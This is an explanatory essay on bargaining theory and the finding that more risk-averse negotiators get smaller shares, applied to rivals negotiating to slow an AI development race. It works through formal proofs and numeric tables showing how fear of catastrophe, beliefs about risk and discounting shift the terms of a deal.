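# Risk aversion as a bargaining disadvantage, and what it implies for the race to build advanced AI

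## Bargaining, disagreement and attitudes to risk

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that deals with parties who would all gain from cooperating but want different terms. One of its best-known results, which Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981, is that the more risk-averse of two bargainers tends to get less. This result leads to a puzzle when the bargainers are rivals building advanced artificial intelligence.

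Suppose two rival states or companies are racing to develop AI, and their speed raises the chance of a catastrophe, such as AI systems escaping their makers' control or someone using them to kill a great many people. A deal to slow down would leave both rivals better off, but they would have to agree on who gives up more chips, admits more inspectors or takes a smaller share of the profits. The rival that fears the race more has more to lose if the talks fail, and the other, knowing this, can hold out for better terms. So the more worried side may have to concede more to reduce the danger, which gives each side some reason to be less worried, or to look less worried, than it otherwise would be.

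### The bargaining problem

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates bargaining with a house sale. Aruna will sell her house for anything above £50,000, and Mohan will pay anything up to £70,000. Any price in between benefits both, so they share an interest in trading, but each extra pound on the price moves a pound from Mohan to Aruna, so their interests conflict over the terms. They are bargaining over how to divide the £20,000 between their limits, which is called the surplus. Muthoo finds the same structure in talks on conventional arms, nuclear tests and carbon emissions.

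*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave all such situations one mathematical form. Each possible agreement has a utility for each party, a number that measures how much that party likes it. An agreement is then a pair of utilities, which can be plotted as a point on a graph with one party's utility on each axis. The points that the parties could reach together make up the feasible set, S. The disagreement point, d, is the pair of utilities they expect if they reach no agreement. A bargaining problem is the pair (S, d).

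In the simplest example, two parties can divide one unit of something, such as money, however they like. The first gets x and the second gets 1 − x. If each party's utility equals its share, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both get nothing without a deal, d is (0, 0).

The bargaining problem is well behaved under three conditions. Some point in S has to be better for both parties than d, since otherwise they have nothing to bargain about. S has to be closed and bounded, so that a best point exists. S also has to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two feasible points is feasible too. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, illustrates convexity with a couple who cannot agree between the park and the cinema but can always agree to toss a coin. Kıbrıs also points out that an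 agreement takes both parties, whereas either one can bring about d by refusing.

### Expected utility and risk aversion

Coin tosses involve risk, so Nash needed utilities that apply to gambles. He took them from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding work of game theory. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the rule of expected utility theory is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

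In a classroom example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a person with $10,000 can bet on a fair coin, winning $500 or losing $400. The bet would leave her with $10,050 on average, so she takes it if she is risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a gamble and its average for certain. If she is risk-averse, her choice depends on her utility function. Suppose her utility is the square root of her wealth. Refusing gives her a utility of 100, and accepting gives her the average of √9,600 and √10,500, about 100.2, so she narrowly prefers to accept. A person with the same utility function but only $400 would refuse the same bet. Refusing gives her a utility of 20, while accepting leaves her with either nothing or $900, utilities of 0 and 30, which average 15. She turns down a bet that would make her $50 richer on average, and she would even rather end up with $226 for certain than take it.

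The square root has this effect because its graph is concave. It gets less steep as wealth grows, so a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds. If a straight line joins the points on the curve at two levels of wealth, a and b, the line's height at its midpoint is the expected utility of a fair coin toss between a and b. The curve is higher at that level of wealth, and its height there is the utility of having the average for sure. In symbols, u((a + b)/2) ≥ (u(a) + u(b))/2. A risk-neutral party's utility function is a straight line, so the two sides are equal.

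In this theory a single curve describes both how much a party values one more unit when nothing is uncertain and how reluctant it is to gamble. O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018), in *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, call expected utility the standard approach but warn that economists and psychologists have found a series of problems with it as a description of how people choose. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, use a rival theory that separates the two, and under it risk aversion is no longer a bargaining disadvantage. The theorem therefore depends on expected utility, which matters when applying it to governments.

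### Nash's product rule

Nash did not describe offers and counter-offers. He listed properties that any reasonable outcome should have and showed that only one rule has them all. In modern textbooks there are four:

- Pareto efficiency: the parties never settle on one agreement when another would make both of them better off.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
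- Scale invariance: measuring a party's utility on a different scale, as one might switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable, they choose the same one as before.

The only rule that satisfies all four is to choose the feasible point that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over disagreement, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). Economists call the result the Nash bargaining solution.

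The proof starts by choosing units of utility so that d lies at (0, 0) and the point with the largest product lies at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because the line segment from (1, 1) to that point would also be feasible, and the product would exceed 1 somewhere along it. So all of S lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, and we can draw a symmetric square around S with one side on that line. If the square were the feasible set, efficiency and symmetry would give (1, 1). Cutting the square down to S removes only agreements that the parties had not chosen, so the answer is still (1, 1). Scale invariance then lets us return to the original units.

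Kıbrıs illustrates scale invariance with the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff. Doubling the Union's utility from every possible outcome leaves the agreed tariff unchanged, so a party that cares twice as much about everything at stake gets the same terms. Fear can change the terms only by changing how the party values no deal relative to a deal, or how its utility curves between the two.

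*ECO2030*, a graduate lecture (Osborne, 2018), gives a reason, which does not rest on the axioms, to expect real negotiators to maximise the Nash product. In its model, two parties take turns making offers, and every refusal carries a small chance that the talks break down for good. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the terms on which rational players agree approach the Nash bargaining solution. Even when the final split is certain, the negotiation involves risk because whoever turns down an offer could lose the whole deal.

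Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, notes that economists routinely assume Nash's solution when they study wages, or prices between firms, but argues that no single rational decision-maker would choose by it. If an arbitrator has one indivisible object and two claimants, the rule has her prefer tossing a coin to giving the object to either of them. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, she cannot prefer the toss to both of its possible outcomes. This is a stronger objection to the rule as advice to arbitrators than as a forecast of what two self-interested parties will settle for, and the argument about AI uses it only as a forecast. Nash's idealisations are a bigger concern for forecasting, because he assumes highly rational parties who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences completely. Unequal skill is fairly easy to accommodate, since dropping the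 symmetry axiom gives a family of rules that weight the two parties' gains differently, but incomplete knowledge is harder.

### Fallbacks and the division of one unit

When two risk-neutral parties divide the same single unit and get nothing if they fail to agree, the product of their gains is x(1 − x). This is largest at x = 1/2, so they split the unit evenly.

Now suppose the first party expects 0.3 without a deal while the second still expects nothing. The product becomes (x − 0.3)(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.65. The first party gets its 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.7. In general x = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2, so a party's share rises by half of any improvement in its own fallback and half of any decline in the other's.

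Muthoo's house sale works the same way. Suppose house prices may jump while Aruna and Mohan are haggling, which would end their talks and leave her with a profit of £3,000 from another buyer and him with £7,000 from another house. They bargain over the £10,000 that a deal adds to those sums, and splitting it equally gives a price of £58,000. If Aruna's fallback were £8,000 instead, the price would rise to £60,500.

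Not every alternative counts as a fallback in this sense. If Aruna merely holds a standing offer of £59,000 from a third person, and she and Mohan would have agreed on £60,000 anyway, the offer doesn't improve her position, because Mohan can ignore her empty threat to take it. Osborne makes the same distinction, saying that d should be what the parties get if the talks collapse, not what one of them could get by choosing to leave.

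### What AI rivals would bargain over

A deal on AI would cover limits on training (the computation that produces a new model), inspection, who may buy the specialised chips that training requires, and how to divide the gains in revenue, market access or military advantage. The leader would prefer a training cap that freezes everyone where they stand, while the laggard would prefer one that lets it catch up. Inspection would mean letting a rival or a third party into data centres that hold commercial or military secrets. On each of these issues, some range of terms would leave both sides better off than no deal, and within that range one side's concession is the other's gain, as with the price of the house.

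The bargaining is between states, above all the United States and China, which have held talks on AI, and between the handful of companies that train the most capable models. Each side would want the other to agree to pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI so that safety work can keep up.

The race is a natural disagreement point because it goes on while the parties talk and continues if the talks collapse, so a party that can live with racing is under less pressure at every stage. It fits Nash's model badly in two respects. First, he considered only cases in which neither party can affect the other's welfare without its consent, but in an AI race each side's haste endangers both. Each party's d therefore depends on what it expects the other to do and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Second, the theory assumes that the parties keep the agreement they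 reach. If one side could cheat in secret, the value of a deal has to reflect that possibility, and fewer deals are worth having.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that rivals have a reason to lose their fear of an AI catastrophe, and that this makes them less cautious, holds only if all of the following are true.

1. The parties bargain over shares. If one side can impose its terms, or if each would slow down for its own sake whatever the other did, nobody is paying for restraint and fear has no price.

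2. Fear lowers the share. Muthoo's explanation is that the more risk-averse party is more eager to avoid a breakdown, and the other exploits this by asking for more.

3. Fear of AI catastrophe is fear of this kind. A party might dread the race because it thinks disaster likely, because it thinks disaster would be very bad, or because its utility function is strongly curved, and only the last is risk aversion in the economist's sense. Observers may struggle to tell which they are looking at: as Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, points out, the least that a risk-averse bargainer with accurate beliefs will accept can be exactly what a risk-neutral pessimist will accept.

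4. A party can hide its fear or shed it. Nash's bargainers know each other's preferences and so can hide nothing, which means that concealment has to come from a different model. Hiding is feigned indifference: appearing less afraid than one is while one's safety decisions stay the same. Shedding is cultivated indifference: actually becoming less afraid, by choosing leaders, staff, rules or beliefs that discount catastrophe.

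5. The fear that a party sheds is the same fear that governs its safety decisions. A government that picks a fearless negotiator and leaves its regulators alone may lose no caution at all. The harm comes when the people who no longer fear a catastrophe at the negotiating table also decide how much testing a new model gets before its release.

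## Why the more risk-averse party gets the smaller share

The claim that fear lowers a party's share rests on a theorem that Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler published in 1981. It concerns two parties who divide one unit and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first gets utility u(x) from its share x, and the second gets v(1 − x) from the rest. Both utility functions are increasing and concave, and neither party cares how much the other gets.

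### What Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved

The theorem compares a party with a more risk-averse version of itself. A utility function w is more risk averse than u if w = k(u), where k is increasing and concave, meaning that its curve flattens as it rises. For example, the square root of x is more risk averse than x, and the fourth root is more risk averse than the square root. Because k is increasing, w and u rank guaranteed amounts in the same order, but a party with w is more reluctant to gamble.

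*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) lists two other, equivalent definitions. The first is that, for every gamble, a party with w would accept a smaller certain sum in its place than a party with u would. The second is that the more risk-averse function has the higher Arrow-Pratt coefficient at every share. This coefficient, −u″/u′ for a utility function u, measures how sharply the function bends relative to its slope. It is zero for a straight line and 1/(2x) for the square root.

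Replacing the first party's utility function u with a more risk-averse w, while keeping the second party's fixed, raises the second party's utility under the Nash bargaining solution. Since there is only one unit to divide, the first party's share goes down. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler state the theorem in terms of the second party's utility because the first party's utilities before and after the change are on different scales and can't be meaningfully compared.

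Roth had already stated a version of the result in a 1979 book on axiomatic bargaining, and Volij and Winter trace it to a 1977 article by Yakar Kannai, which was mainly about when a concave utility function can represent a person's preferences. The 1981 theorem covers agreements whose outcome is certain. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) showed that the effect can reverse if an agreement is a gamble that might leave a party worse off than no deal.

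### The proof

The Nash bargaining solution is the share x that maximises u(x)v(1 − x). The same x maximises the logarithm of this product, log u(x) + log v(1 − x), which is easier to differentiate. Setting the derivative to zero gives

u′(x)/u(x) = v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x).

Each side is the percentage by which a party's utility changes when its share changes slightly. Suppose the first party has square-root utility, the second is risk-neutral, and they are considering an even split. If the first gives up a hundredth of the unit, its utility falls by about 1%, from √0.50 (about 0.707) to √0.49 (0.70). The second's utility rises by 2%, from 0.50 to 0.51. The product of their utilities goes up, so an even split can't be the Nash bargaining solution.

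As x grows, u gets larger and u′ gets no larger, so the left side of the equation falls. The second party's share shrinks, so the right side rises by the same reasoning. The two sides are therefore equal at only one share, which we call x*.

Now we replace u with w = k(u). Scale invariance lets us choose units in which the utility of no deal is still zero, so k(0) = 0. By the chain rule, w′/w = u′ · k′(u)/k(u). Because k is concave and starts at the origin, it is less steep at any point than the straight line from the origin to that point, so k′(u) is smaller than k(u)/u. Therefore w′/w is smaller than u′/u at every share.

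At x*, the left side of the equation is now smaller than the right side. Moving a little of the unit from the first party to the second lowers the first party's utility by a smaller percentage than it raises the second's, so the product of their utilities goes up. The new solution therefore gives the first party less than x*, which is the theorem's conclusion.

With square-root utility against a risk-neutral opponent, the equation becomes 1/(2x) = 1/(1 − x), so x = 1/3. Two risk-neutral parties would split the unit evenly, so risk aversion lowers the first party's share by a sixth of the total. More generally, if the parties' utilities are their shares raised to the powers a and b, the first party gets a/(a + b). A party therefore loses by being more risk averse than its opponent, but two equally risk-averse parties still get half each if both become more risk averse by the same amount.

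The proof compares the two ratios only at x*. Rausser and Simon use this to show that the theorem still holds if the first party becomes more averse only to gambles over shares between zero and x*. Its attitude to gambles over larger shares makes no difference. The bad outcomes matter so much that a party can even do better by becoming more risk averse about everything except them.

### Fear of ruin

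Turning both sides of the equation upside down gives a more intuitive version of the theorem:

u(x)/u′(x) = v(1 − x)/v′(1 − x).

The ratio u/u′ is known as the fear of ruin. It comes from *Power and Taxes* (Kurz and Aumann, 1977), which studied how a majority would tax a minority if every citizen kept some right that stopped the majority from simply taking their income. According to *Fear of Ruin* (Foncel and Treich, 2005), the name reflects the idea, from a conversation with the economist Kenneth Arrow, that the ratio captures a person's attitude to risking her whole fortune.

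Foncel and Treich explain the ratio through insurance. If a person has a small probability of losing everything she owns, the most she would pay to remove that risk is roughly the probability multiplied by her fear of ruin. A risk-neutral person's fear of ruin equals her wealth, so with $10,000 she would pay up to $100 to remove a 1% chance of losing it all. With square-root utility, her fear of ruin is twice her wealth, so she would pay up to about $200 (exactly $199). Fear of ruin also rises with wealth, partly because a richer person has more to lose and partly because each dollar she spends on insurance matters less to her.

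At the Nash bargaining solution, both parties have the same fear of ruin. In the example, the risk-averse party's fear of ruin is 2x and the risk-neutral party's is 1 − x, so both equal 2/3 when x is 1/3. With an even split, the risk-averse party's fear of ruin would be 1 and its opponent's only 0.5, so the risk-averse party's share has to fall until the two are equal.

Foncel and Treich describe this bargaining as a series of gambles. Whenever a party holds out for a little more, it risks losing everything it has won in the talks so far, and the greater its fear of ruin, the less willing it is to take that risk. "Ruin" here means that the talks fail and the parties get their disagreement utilities, so the fear of ruin is the fear of losing the deal. A government in talks on AI might have a strong fear of ruin because a deal would bring valuable chip sales, even if it hardly worried about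 an AI catastrophe.

A party that is more risk averse in the sense of the 1981 theorem always has more fear of ruin, but Foncel and Treich show that the converse is false. The 1981 proof uses only the ratio u′/u, so the theorem also holds under the weaker condition that the party has more fear of ruin at every share.

More fear of ruin can make a party fight harder instead of yielding. Foncel and Treich model an armed conflict in which two parties each turn part of their resources into weapons. The winner takes a prize that depends on the resources both have left, and the loser gets nothing. If the prize depends equally on both parties' remaining resources, the party with more fear of ruin arms more heavily and is more likely to win. Spending on weapons shrinks the prize but makes losing everything less likely. If two identical parties both become more afraid of ruin, both spend more on weapons.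 So a government terrified of losing an AI race might race faster and still accept worse terms in talks to end it.

### Two other rules for dividing the gain

The theorem would be less interesting if it held only under Nash's rule. The best-known alternative is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. It drops independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that removing unchosen agreements should not change the outcome. One criticism of that axiom is that the removed agreements may have included the best one a party could have hoped for, and a reasonable compromise might take that loss into account.

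The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the highest utility it could get from any agreement. In the example, that highest utility is 1 for both parties, so the risk-averse party's share x satisfies √x = 1 − x. This gives x ≈ 0.38, and each party gets about 62% of its maximum utility. The risk-averse party gets more than under Nash's rule but still less than half.

Peitler favours a third rule, relative utilitarianism, because it fits how a rational arbitrator would choose. It measures each party's utility on a scale from 0 for no deal to 1 for that party's best agreement, then selects the agreement with the highest total. In the example, √x + (1 − x) is highest at x = 0.25. Compared with an even split, the risk-averse party loses about 0.21 units of utility and its opponent gains 0.25.

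The table shows what a party gets from a risk-neutral opponent under each rule as its own utility function becomes more concave.

| Party's utility | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (risk-neutral) | 0.50 | 0.50 | any share |
| square root of x | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| fourth root of x | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| tenth root of x | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The relative utilitarian rule does not determine how two risk-neutral parties split the unit, because their utilities add up to 1 under any split.

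The pattern also holds for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, by the second theorem in the 1981 paper. If two utility functions both run from 0 to 1, the more concave one is higher everywhere in between. A party that becomes more risk averse would therefore have a larger fraction of its maximum utility at the old agreement than its opponent has, so it has to give up some of its share to make the fractions equal again.

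Unlike the two standard solutions, the relative utilitarian rule does not guarantee that greater risk aversion reduces a party's share, although it usually does. The division under this rule depends on how steep the two utility functions are at the agreement. A more concave function is steeper at small shares and flatter at large ones, so a party that starts with a very small share can sometimes gain by becoming more risk averse.

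### Who concedes first

None of these rules describes what happens during the talks. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen described that process in 1930, twenty years before Nash, and John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that Zeuthen's account leads to Nash's solution. *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* (Dias and Vetschera, 2019) sets out the modern version.

Suppose both parties have made a proposal. Each can accept the other's proposal or insist on its own and risk a breakdown. The highest probability of breakdown at which a party would still insist is its concession limit. If a party demands s, has an offer of b and gets zero utility without a deal, its limit is

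(u(s) − u(b))/u(s).

The party with the lower limit makes the next concession, because it is less able to tolerate the risk that the talks will fail.

Suppose the first party demands half of the unit, and the second offers it 0.2, keeping 0.8. The second party is risk-neutral. It would get 0.5 by giving in and might get 0.8 by insisting, so the highest chance of breakdown it will tolerate is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If the first party is also risk-neutral, its limit is 0.3/0.5, or 0.60. The second party has the much lower limit, so it has to improve its offer.

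Now suppose the first party has square-root utility instead. Accepting 0.2 gives it a utility of 0.447, and winning 0.5 would give it 0.707, so its limit is about 0.37. This is just below the second party's 0.375, so the first party has to concede, even though only the curvature of its utility function has changed.

If the first party cuts its demand to 0.45, its limit becomes 0.33 and the second party's becomes 0.31, so the second party must concede next. If it raises its offer to 0.25, the limits become 0.25 for the first party and 0.27 for the second, and the first must concede again. The two proposals close in on 1/3, which is the Nash bargaining solution, because the party with the lower limit is always the one whose proposal has the smaller Nash product. At the start, the products were 0.354 for the first party's proposal and 0.358 for the second's. To make its opponent concede next,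 a party has to make a proposal with a higher product than its opponent's, so the product keeps rising until it reaches its maximum.

Dias and Vetschera find it odd that, in this account, each party worries that the other will walk out but never considers walking out itself. To fix this, they suppose that a party leaves only if a better opportunity turns up elsewhere during the talks. They also let each party have expectations about the outcome. A confident party expects final terms close to its own proposal, and a less confident one expects terms close to its opponent's.

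In their version, the outcome depends on the ratio of the two parties' confidence, and the more confident party makes smaller concessions. If they are equally confident, the result is the ordinary Nash bargaining solution. Otherwise, the parties maximise a product that gives more weight to the more confident party's gain. If two risk-neutral parties bargain and one is half as confident as the other, the less confident one gets 1/3 of the gain, the same share as a party with square-root utility and ordinary confidence. An observer could not tell from the terms whether a government that accepted a third of the gain was risk averse or expected to be outbargained.

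Concession limits, like Nash's solution, assume that the parties know each other's utility functions, so neither can pretend to be less risk averse than it is.

### Why risk matters when nothing is left to chance

In the 1981 theorem, the parties agree on a definite division, and the risk-averse party in the example gets 1/3 for certain. Volij and Winter ask why its attitude to gambling should affect an agreement that contains no gamble. Allowing the parties to agree on a lottery does not resolve the puzzle, because two risk-averse parties would still choose a definite division under Nash's rule. If both parties enjoy risk, Nash's rule has them toss a coin for the whole unit, and how much they enjoy risk does not affect the terms, even though the agreement is now a gamble.

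Roth's answer was that bargaining itself is risky, because neither party knows what the other will do. In *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining* (1978), he had already treated the prospect of bargaining as something a person can prefer or avoid, like a lottery ticket, and showed that its value to her depends on what he called her strategic risk posture. She might prefer 40 cents for certain to the chance to bargain over a dollar, even if she expected to get 50 cents on average.

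Volij and Winter credit the term "strategic risk" for this uncertainty to Roth (1985), in *A Note on Risk Aversion in a Perfect Equilibrium Model of Bargaining*. As they explain his view, each party doesn't know what the other will do, so it attaches some probability to the talks ending without an agreement, and that possibility weighs more heavily on a risk-averse party.

They object that these probabilities appear nowhere in Nash's model, so it is unclear how the probabilities could affect its solution. This is a fair criticism of the 1950 model, but it has less force against later ones. In Osborne's alternating-offers model, which also leads to Nash's solution, the small chance of breakdown after each refusal is the probability that Roth had in mind. The parties agree at once, so breakdown never occurs, but the possibility of it determines what each will accept. Real talks between governments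 carry plenty of this risk, since a leader may lose office or a crisis may end the talks before anyone signs.

Curvature can matter even if nobody fears a breakdown, because delay can have the same effect. Suppose that waiting one round reduces the utility of any share by a tenth. A risk-neutral party would accept 0.90 now instead of 1 in the next round, while a party with square-root utility would accept 0.81, because √0.81 is 0.9. Kohlscheen and O'Connell (2008) analyse a model in *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* in which two parties take turns making offers and lose only time when they refuse. In this model, a party with square-root utility behaves like a risk-neutral party that is twice as impatient. Against an equally impatient risk-neutral opponent, it gets 1/3, the same as under Nash's rule. However, Kohlscheen and O'Connell also construct utility functions for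 which more risk aversion brings a larger share.

In this version nobody gambles, and "risk aversion" describes how quickly a party's utility levels off as its share grows. A party whose utility levels off quickly gains little by waiting for a bigger share, so it settles early. The bargaining disadvantage therefore arises only if refusing an offer is harmful, either because the talks might collapse or because delay causes a loss.

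## What it can mean not to fear an AI catastrophe

In talks about AI, refusing an offer is risky because without a deal the race continues and may end in catastrophe. A government that isn't troubled by this can hold out for better terms, but it could be untroubled for several different reasons.

Suppose two governments could slow the race together, and one of them declares that racing doesn't frighten it. Any of these might be true of it:

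- Its utility function has little curvature, so it doesn't mind gambling with its share of the gain. This is the subject of the 1981 theorem.
- It has a small catastrophe loss, L, meaning that it doesn't think a catastrophe would be very bad. The unit of L is the whole gain that the parties are dividing. With L = 10, a government would give up ten times that gain to prevent a catastrophe that was otherwise certain.
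- It sees a low race risk, p, which is the probability that a race without a deal ends in catastrophe.
- It discounts the future heavily, so a catastrophe ten years away hardly counts.

People would ordinarily call a government without any of these attitudes "risk averse about AI". Suppose a race has a 90% chance of ending well, worth 0.3, and a 10% chance of catastrophe. A government that would rather have nothing than run this race looks risk averse. But a risk-neutral government would also refuse if its loss from catastrophe, L, were above 2.7, because its expected loss would then exceed its expected gain of 0.27.

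### The share when no deal means a race

To see what L and p do without any help from curvature, we can assume that both parties are risk-neutral over shares. Let w be what the race is worth to a party if it ends well, averaged over its chances of winning and losing. The party's disagreement point is then

d = (1 − p)w − pL.

Lippman and McCardle (2012), in *Embedded Nash Bargaining*, show that risk-neutral parties divide the gain in the usual way even when their fallbacks are uncertain. The first party's share is therefore still

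x = 1/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

The formula assumes that a deal removes the danger completely, although a real deal would probably leave some. The table applies the formula with w = 0.3 for both parties. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates of what any government believes.

| First party | Rival | d₁ | d₂ | First party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1, L = 1 | p = 0.1, L = 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
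| p = 0.1, L = 1 | p = 0.1, L = 0 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| p = 0.2, L = 1 | p = 0.1, L = 1 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.435 |
| p = 0.1, L = 10 | p = 0.1, L = 1 | −0.73 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

If the rival does not care about a catastrophe, the first party's share falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Its share falls slightly more if the two parties instead disagree about the odds. The party that expects a 20% risk loses 0.05 because it expects more harm from the race, and another 0.015 because it sees a smaller chance that the race will end well and give it the 0.3.

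L has no natural limit, so it can do much more damage to a party's bargaining position. With L = 10, the first party's share is only 0.05, and with L = 11 it would get nothing. The first party would still be glad to sign at L = 10, because the deal is 0.78 better for it than the race. The rival gains the same amount, going from 0.17 to 0.95.

A larger L also increases the effect of disagreements about p. If both parties had L = 10, and one put the risk at 20% and the other at 10%, the gap between their fallbacks would be 1.03 instead of 0.13. The more worried party would then have to give up the whole unit and still owe something.

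Disagreements of this size are easy to imagine. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) cites survey data from more than 2,700 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control, and the rest presumably thought the chance was lower.

Their preprint also points to a problem with the last row of the table. In its model, two states each choose between pausing and racing to build superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at almost all economically relevant work. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The model expresses the loss from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

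Suppose two equally capable states are in a race where the loser gets nothing, and racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. By the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, each state prefers to pause if the other does once the cost exceeds about 1.6. Above about 8.9, it prefers to pause even if the other races. Their unit differs from the one in the table, but a party with L = 10 may well be above the second threshold. Its rival would then know that the party was going to stop anyway, and would have little reason to offer it anything.

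The more fearful party gets less in every case in the table, but both parties are risk-neutral, so none of these differences in share comes from the 1981 theorem. Most of what people call risk aversion about AI would probably work this way, by making the race look worse to one party and so lowering its disagreement point. This effect shifts the terms in the same direction as the theorem but needs fewer assumptions, because a risk-neutral party values a gamble at its average even under the rival theory that Volij and Winter use.

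There is also some laboratory evidence that beliefs matter more than risk aversion. Dickinson measured his subjects' risk aversion through ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. He then had pairs of them bargain anonymously for 15 rounds and, in two of the three versions of the experiment, left them uncertain what they would get if they failed to agree. On average the subjects were risk averse but too optimistic about what would happen without a deal. The optimists took more aggressive positions and were significantly more likely to end without an agreement. Risk aversion had no significant effect on how often the talks failed, though there was some evidence that it led to softer positions and lower earnings.

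The optimism in that experiment was about a payoff, and its closest equivalent in an AI race is confidence about winning. That confidence raises w as well as lowering p. If both parties are so sure of winning that each values its fallback at 0.6, no agreement can satisfy both, because the fallbacks add up to more than the one unit being divided. This can happen even if both parties fear a catastrophe.

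### Curvature when the fallback is a gamble

Curvature has a much larger effect once the fallback includes a possible catastrophe. Lippman and McCardle give an example in which two people dispute an asset worth $1 million and can either settle or wait for a court to decide. One of them would get $405,000 from the court on average, but he is highly risk averse and his opponent is not. If the opponent can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, the risk-averse party settles for $111,907. His legal costs would have been $11,000, so he gives up nearly all of the difference to avoid the gamble. They also prove more generally that when the fallback payoff is random, a party's payoff under Nash's rule falls as its own risk aversion rises.

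We can also apply exponential utility functions to the AI race. A risk-averse party with utility 1 − e^(−x) would accept 0.38 for certain instead of a coin toss for the whole unit, while a gambler with utility e^x − 1 would want 0.62. The next table shows the certain amount that each would consider equivalent to a race with w = 0.3 and p = 0.1.

| Party | Race worth, if L = 1 | Race worth, if L = 10 |
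|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 0.06 | −7.70 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.17 | −0.73 |
| Gambler | 0.22 | 0.19 |

With L = 1 for both parties, the risk-averse party gets a share of 0.41 against a risk-neutral rival, 0.09 less than an even split. If the race were worth 0.17 to it, as it is to the rival, it would get 0.47. So its reluctance to gamble over the division, which is the effect in the 1981 theorem, accounts for only 0.03 of the loss, and its dislike of the race accounts for the other 0.06. With L = 10, it would treat a 10% chance of losing 10 as almost as bad as losing 8 for certain, and its attitude to gambling over shares would hardly matter.

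In *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, Li, Sun and colleagues separate these two effects mathematically for parties whose utility functions have the same general shape. When a party becomes more risk averse, it bargains more weakly over a surplus of a given size. It also puts a lower value on a risky fallback, which makes the surplus larger. If the agreement itself carries no risk, greater risk aversion always helps the opponent, because both effects do.

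The result is less dependable if the agreement is also a gamble. Zilcha, Zhou and Safra (1990), in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Risky Outcomes*, examined talks in which both the agreement and the disagreement point are risky. As Li and colleagues summarise it, they showed that an increase in one party's risk aversion then need not make the opponent better off. A more risk-averse party also puts a lower value on a risky agreement, so there may be less to divide. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, this is more likely to hurt the opponent when the agreement is very risky and the more risk-averse party's fallback is fairly safe. A deal that slowed an AI race would normally be safer than no deal, so one party's greater risk aversion should still benefit the other unless the deal left much of the danger in place.

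### Discounting

Heavy discounting can help or harm a bargainer, depending on what it discounts. Suppose that both parties put the catastrophe loss at 10 and the race risk at 0.1. They expect any catastrophe to come in ten years, but the benefits of the race and of the deal to come at once. One party cares as much about the future as about the present. The other values each year at nine-tenths of the year before, so it treats a loss of 10 in ten years as a loss of about 3.5 today. This second party's fallback is then −0.08 instead of −0.73, and it gets 0.83 of the unit, leaving the patient party with 0.17.

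In most bargaining theory, impatience weakens a party's position. Lippman and McCardle find that a party's payoff falls as it becomes more impatient and rises as its opponent does. A president who wanted a signing ceremony before an election would be impatient in this sense, and the other side could demand concessions in return for signing in time. The same president might not care what AI systems do after his term ends, which would strengthen his position. An observer who knew only that he was short-sighted couldn't tell which effect was larger.

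Discounting would also be hard to tell from a low L or a low p. A government that counts a distant loss of 10 as 3.5 has almost the same fallback as one that thinks a catastrophe would be a third as bad, or a third as likely. Dickinson illustrates the same problem with a bargainer who will get either 100 or 200, with equal odds, if the talks fail. If he is risk-neutral, he will accept 150 instead, and with square-root utility he will accept about 146. But if he has square-root utility and thinks the chance of getting 200 is 54%, he holds out for about 150, just as the risk-neutral bargainer does.

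### A loss that both sides would suffer

A house seller's worry about being stuck with the house is no problem for the buyer. But an AI catastrophe could ruin both parties, whichever of them caused it, so Roussel and colleagues treat it as a public cost.

If both parties have the same beliefs and the same L, the danger has no effect on the terms. With p = 0.1, each gets half of the unit whether L is 0 or 10 for both, but the surplus from agreeing rises from 0.46 to 2.46. Shared fear makes a deal much more valuable to both parties without worsening the terms for either. One party gains an advantage only if their fears differ.

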